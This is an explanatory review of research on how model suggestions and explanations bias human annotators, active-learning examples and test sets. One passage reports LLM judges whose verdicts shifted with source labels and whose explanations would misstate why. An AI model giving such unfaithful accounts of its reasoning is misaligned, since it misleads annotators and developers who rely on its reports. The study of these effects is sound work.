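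The demonstration used an artificial dataset of 941 blue and 100 red points. The red points form 25 small clusters on a grid, and the blue ones fill the space between them. A classifier that starts with five labelled points has examples from only one or two of the red clusters. Uncertainty sampling then picks points to label on the borders of the clusters already found and discovers only a fraction of the others.

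In a follow-up, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, measured the bias as

$$\text{NB}=F_1(\text{examples shown})-F_1(\text{test set})$$

which is positive when the examples make the model look better than it is. On the coloured points, uncertainty sampling had an average F1 of 0.52 on the test set and a bias of 0.34, so a person who judged the model by its questions would have put it at about 0.86.

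The danger seems confined to models with such blind spots. On 15 ordinary datasets without added blind spots, uncertainty sampling, which selects hard examples, made the model look worse than it was in 12, including the census data on income, where the bias was −0.15. This fits the result of Ghai and colleagues, whose workers didn't notice that the late model was better unless they saw explanations. When the researchers planted blind spots in the same datasets by flipping the labels of ten small clusters in each, the bias was positive every time, meaning the model looked better than it was. The size of that bias is hard to interpret because many of the values are above 1, which is impossible for a difference between two F1 scores.

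Their remedy is to let the person choose the examples. After each round of training, the program summarises the whole model's behaviour in readable form, and the person looks for a case where the summary is wrong. The early version described the model as ten clusters of points, while the later one, called HINTER, extracts between 5 and 30 rules. On data about hepatitis patients, one rule predicted death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose alkaline phosphate level was above 73. A doctor could quickly reject such a rule and supply the case of a patient who fit it but survived. Similarly, a rule that labels every white animal "sheep" would be visible even though the classifier never selects a white wolf for labelling.

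The person corrects the summary, not the model, and this limits what the method can guarantee. If $h$ is the model, $h^*$ the correct one, and $g$ and $g^*$ are their summaries, the error satisfies

$$L(h,h^*)\le L(h,g)+L(g,g^*)+L(g^*,h^*)\le L(g,g^*)+2\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the largest possible disagreement between a model and its summary. An ideal teacher can bring the middle term to zero, but the $2\rho$ remains. A summary that disagrees with the model on 15% of cases would guarantee only that the final error is at most 30%.

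On the coloured points, HINTER reached an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty sampling. On the 15 ordinary datasets it was about as good as the alternatives, with the best average or a tie for it in eight. All the users were simulated. To imitate inattentive people, the researchers made the program choose rule $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\theta m_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta m_j}}$$

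where $m_i$ is one minus the rule's F1 score and a larger $\theta$ means a more attentive user. If one rule is worse than another by 0.1 on this scale, a user with $\theta=100$ is about 22,000 times as likely to pick the worse rule, one with $\theta=10$ is 2.7 times as likely, and one with $\theta=1$ hardly distinguishes them. Lowering $\theta$ to 10 cost little accuracy. But even the least attentive simulated user always returned a genuine mistake for as long as the rules contained any. A real person might reject a sound rule and insist on a wrong example, as the annotators of blurred faces spoiled boxes that were already right.

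Popordanoska and colleagues count their method's negative bias on every ordinary dataset as a success. The bias follows almost entirely from the design, because the person supplies only cases that the model gets wrong. On the coloured points the bias was −0.69 with an F1 of 0.70, so the model failed on practically every example the person handled. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right that people remember the errors they correct, a person in this position would come to distrust a model that is mostly sound. The rules also show what the model gets right, which might offset this effect, but experiments with simulated users can't show whether they do.

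## Annotators labelling text with a language model's answer and reasons in view

Annotators now often start from a label suggested by a language model, sometimes with a few sentences of reasons, and accept or change it. The workers who labelled income profiles agreed more with a model when they saw its prediction, and more still when they saw a bar chart of its reasons. Written reasons could have a stronger effect, whether a good argument helps an annotator notice something she would have missed or a fluent bad one persuades her to abandon the right answer.

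### Explanations that are only more text

In the income experiment, the program retrained the model after every answer. But developers who ask people to check a language model's suggestions normally leave the model unchanged during the work, so an annotator's mistake can't affect the next suggestion. The mistake still stays in the dataset and affects whatever the developer later trains or tests on it.

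The bars in the income experiment showed the numbers that the model added up to get its prediction. But a language model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached the label.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models judged pairs of summaries. A single model had written both summaries, but the researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by traditional machine learning. Compared with their blind verdicts, the judges shifted between 0.29 and 0.51 of their probability towards the verdict that the labels favoured, and essentially none the other way. The summaries hadn't changed, so the labels caused the shift. An explanation that credited the new verdict to clearer writing would be false.

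Developers can penalize a weight when someone objects to its bar in a chart of feature weights, but an objection to a sentence in a generated explanation doesn't identify anything in particular inside the model, so developers can do less with it.

### Separating the label from the explanation

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, compared annotators who saw no suggestion, a suggested label, or a suggested label with an explanation. A language model first labelled the texts and explained each label. A second program then scored the labels for reliability, and people relabelled the texts whose labels scored lowest. The tasks were to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and to decide which side a text takes on an issue.

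According to a summary by Megagon Labs, a research lab involved in the study, people judged the sentence pairs most accurately when they saw both the label and the explanation. On the other task, what they were shown made no significant difference. When the model was right, seeing its label made people more accurate, and seeing the explanation as well made them more accurate still. When it was wrong, the label lowered their accuracy, and adding the explanation had no further effect.

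That may not hold generally, because an experiment that separated the parts of a model's output more finely suggests that explanations add to the harm from wrong labels. If they helped with right labels and did no extra harm with wrong ones, they would be worth showing.

### Ten groups checking the same facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited on Prolific whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. The participants could search the web. Three trained raters had already judged each sentence, and their majority vote served as the correct label.

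The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as an assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict of the usable runs, and used the size of the majority as the assistant's confidence.

The main results concern 280 sentences on which that confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant's verdict was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The researchers deliberately chose the assistant's weakest cases because people did better than it only on those, so the 60.5% is not an estimate of how often language models are right, especially current ones.

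Ten separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings in three of the groups.

| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

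The 45% is derived from the other figures in its row and the assistant's 60.5%, rather than published. Only the display of search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict improved ratings when the assistant was right but made them much worse when it was wrong. By these averages, the fuller display would produce more accurate ratings than the search results and quotations alone only if the assistant were right on more than about three-quarters of the sentences. But where the assistant was very confident, it was more accurate than every group of people, so there was little reason to ask them.

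One group saw only the verdict, essentially a suggested label without reasons. It helped people when it was right. When it was wrong, it lowered the odds of a correct rating by at most 29%, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. When people also saw the reasoning and quotations, a wrong verdict lowered the odds by 54% (p < 0.001). The explanation therefore seems to have made a wrong label more damaging, contrary to what Wang and colleagues found. The size of the extra harm is uncertain because the researchers compared each display with no help rather than with each other.

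People who saw a wrong verdict with a confidence score also did significantly worse than people without help (p = 0.042), even though the score was never above 62% on these sentences.

The assistant's verdict came from a vote among about 33 usable runs, but the reasoning on display came from only one of them, so it did not describe how the assistant had reached the verdict. A scoring model trained on people's preferences chose that run from those that agreed with the vote, which may have made wrong verdicts look better supported than they were. The researchers showed another group two texts, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This group did no worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong, but no better when it was right.

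Everyone who saw the assistant's output also read a warning that it could be misleading. Even when the researchers offered a bonus of an hour's pay for 80% accuracy, the full explanation lowered annotators' accuracy on sentences where the assistant's verdict was wrong.

Practice raised people's unaided accuracy on the whole set from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and the full display with a confidence score made people less accurate (p = 0.004). In the income experiment, by contrast, explanations had helped the annotators who knew the task best. The practised fact-checkers were better than the model on the difficult sentences, so following its advice was more likely to lower their accuracy.

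Jain and colleagues report speed only for all the groups combined, and they didn't analyse people's ratings of their own confidence. Their experiment therefore can't show whether any display saved time or made annotators more confident.

### Reasons that a reader can check

Experiments on question answering, a related task, help explain why quotations did better than arguments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 participants answered difficult questions with the help of a fictitious language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

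Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right, better than the model's own 60%. People shown the explanation also recovered from 47.5% of the model's wrong answers, more than with any other display.

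An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A fact-checker who reads a summary of the evidence has to consult other sources to check it. That would explain the contrast between the experiments, although they differ in much else. For labelling, it suggests that written reasons are safest when annotators can verify them from the text they are labelling.

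### Themes in conversations about vaccination

Many labelling tasks have no answer that an expert could look up. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied one such task with 410 crowd workers. They used suggested labels without explanations, so their results measure only the effect of the label.

In the main task, workers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown either as a list, as a list credited to AI, or already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

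People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without the model's suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on simple questions that checked their understanding.

A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could see them. The task has no independent answer key, so the researchers couldn't tell when the model was right. The suggestions may have improved some of the labels by reminding annotators of themes they would have overlooked.

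### A test set that flatters the model

Developers use people's labels to test models as well as to train them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's majority labels, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. GPT-4's gain on individual themes ranged from zero, for talk about life after the pandemic, to 0.56, for health education and support.

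A little algebra shows why. Let $a$ be the share of texts on which a model matches independent annotators, and let $s$ be the share of the other texts on which they would switch to the model's label after seeing it. If nobody switches the other way, the model appears to match people on

$$a'=a+s(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-a'=(1-s)(1-a)$$

If a model is right on 60% of texts ($a=0.6$) and annotators accept half of its mistakes ($s=0.5$), it will appear to be right on 80%. This halves the apparent error rate however good the model is, so a model that is wrong on 4% of texts will appear to be wrong on 2%. Better models therefore lead to fewer bad labels, but the test is still biased in their favour.

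Showing annotators one model's suggestions also biases comparisons between models. Suppose that each text has one of two labels, and that models A and B both match independent annotators on 60% of texts, with unrelated mistakes. Annotators then see A's suggestions and switch to A's label on half of the texts where they would have disagreed with it. On the resulting test set, A scores 80% and B scores 56%, although they are equally good. Real language models often make similar mistakes, so B's score might rise as well. GPT-4's themes matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, a closer match than either model had with the control group's themes.

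### Disagreement that disappears

Annotators who see the same suggestion also agree more with one another. Without suggestions, all five annotators chose only 8% of GPT-4's themes. With suggestions, the share was 28% to 38%, and was highest when the themes were already highlighted on the form.

Agreement can rise in this way without any gain in accuracy. Suppose Ana and Ben each match the model on 60% of texts, independently of each other, and use two labels equally often. They agree with each other on 52% of texts ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), which gives a kappa of 0.04. If each then switches to the model's label on half of the texts where they differed from it, they agree on 68% ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), and kappa rises to 0.36. Someone judging the dataset by kappa would think the annotators now understood the task better, when they had only moved towards the model's labels.

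The lost disagreement may have been useful. People sometimes differ because a text is ambiguous or, like the film review, contains more than one good reason. If everyone accepts the same suggestion, a developer can no longer use disagreement to find these cases.

The suggestions can also change the conclusions drawn about people from their labelled text. In the control group's labels, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination, with 4 excerpts. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's list, it had 19 excerpts and tied for second most common. A health department using the labels from this second group would form a different view of residents. Schroeder and colleagues point out that it would be good for annotators to converge on the model's labels if those labels were more correct than people's, but that this is hard to establish in a subjective task.

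### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting a suggestion usually takes less work than correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to type the right ones. Those who had to type corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong figures. Participants' attitudes to AI before the task were the strongest predictor of how well they did.

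Explanatory interactive learning requires similar extra work, because people who object to a reason have to mark what is wrong with it. If that discourages them as typing a number did, they will let more wrong reasons pass than they misjudge. A developer could let people flag a bad explanation with one click and ask for the details separately.

Most evidence that suggestions reduce workload comes from weaker study designs. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators of social media posts about vaccines reported over 60% less exhaustion when they had a model's labels and explanations. The researchers introduced both together, so they can't tell which one helped. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 text fragments. When they later labelled without the model's answers, they took about 50% longer and agreed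 only slightly less. This suggests that the model's answers saved time and caused little anchoring, but the result comes from only two people.

Schroeder and colleagues propose showing the model's confidence, or several alternatives, to weaken the model's influence. The fact-checking experiment gives little support to either idea. People followed wrong verdicts even when the verdicts' confidence scores were low, and they were no more accurate with two opposing arguments than with no help.

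A simpler safeguard, which Ghai and colleagues suggested but did not test, is to ask for the person's label before showing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about the characteristics of speakers, used this method to preserve independent judgements. The model still caught some cases that people had missed, such as the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Labelling first may add little time, since Schroeder's annotators worked no faster with suggestions. It also produces labels that the model couldn't have influenced, which a developer can use to test the model.
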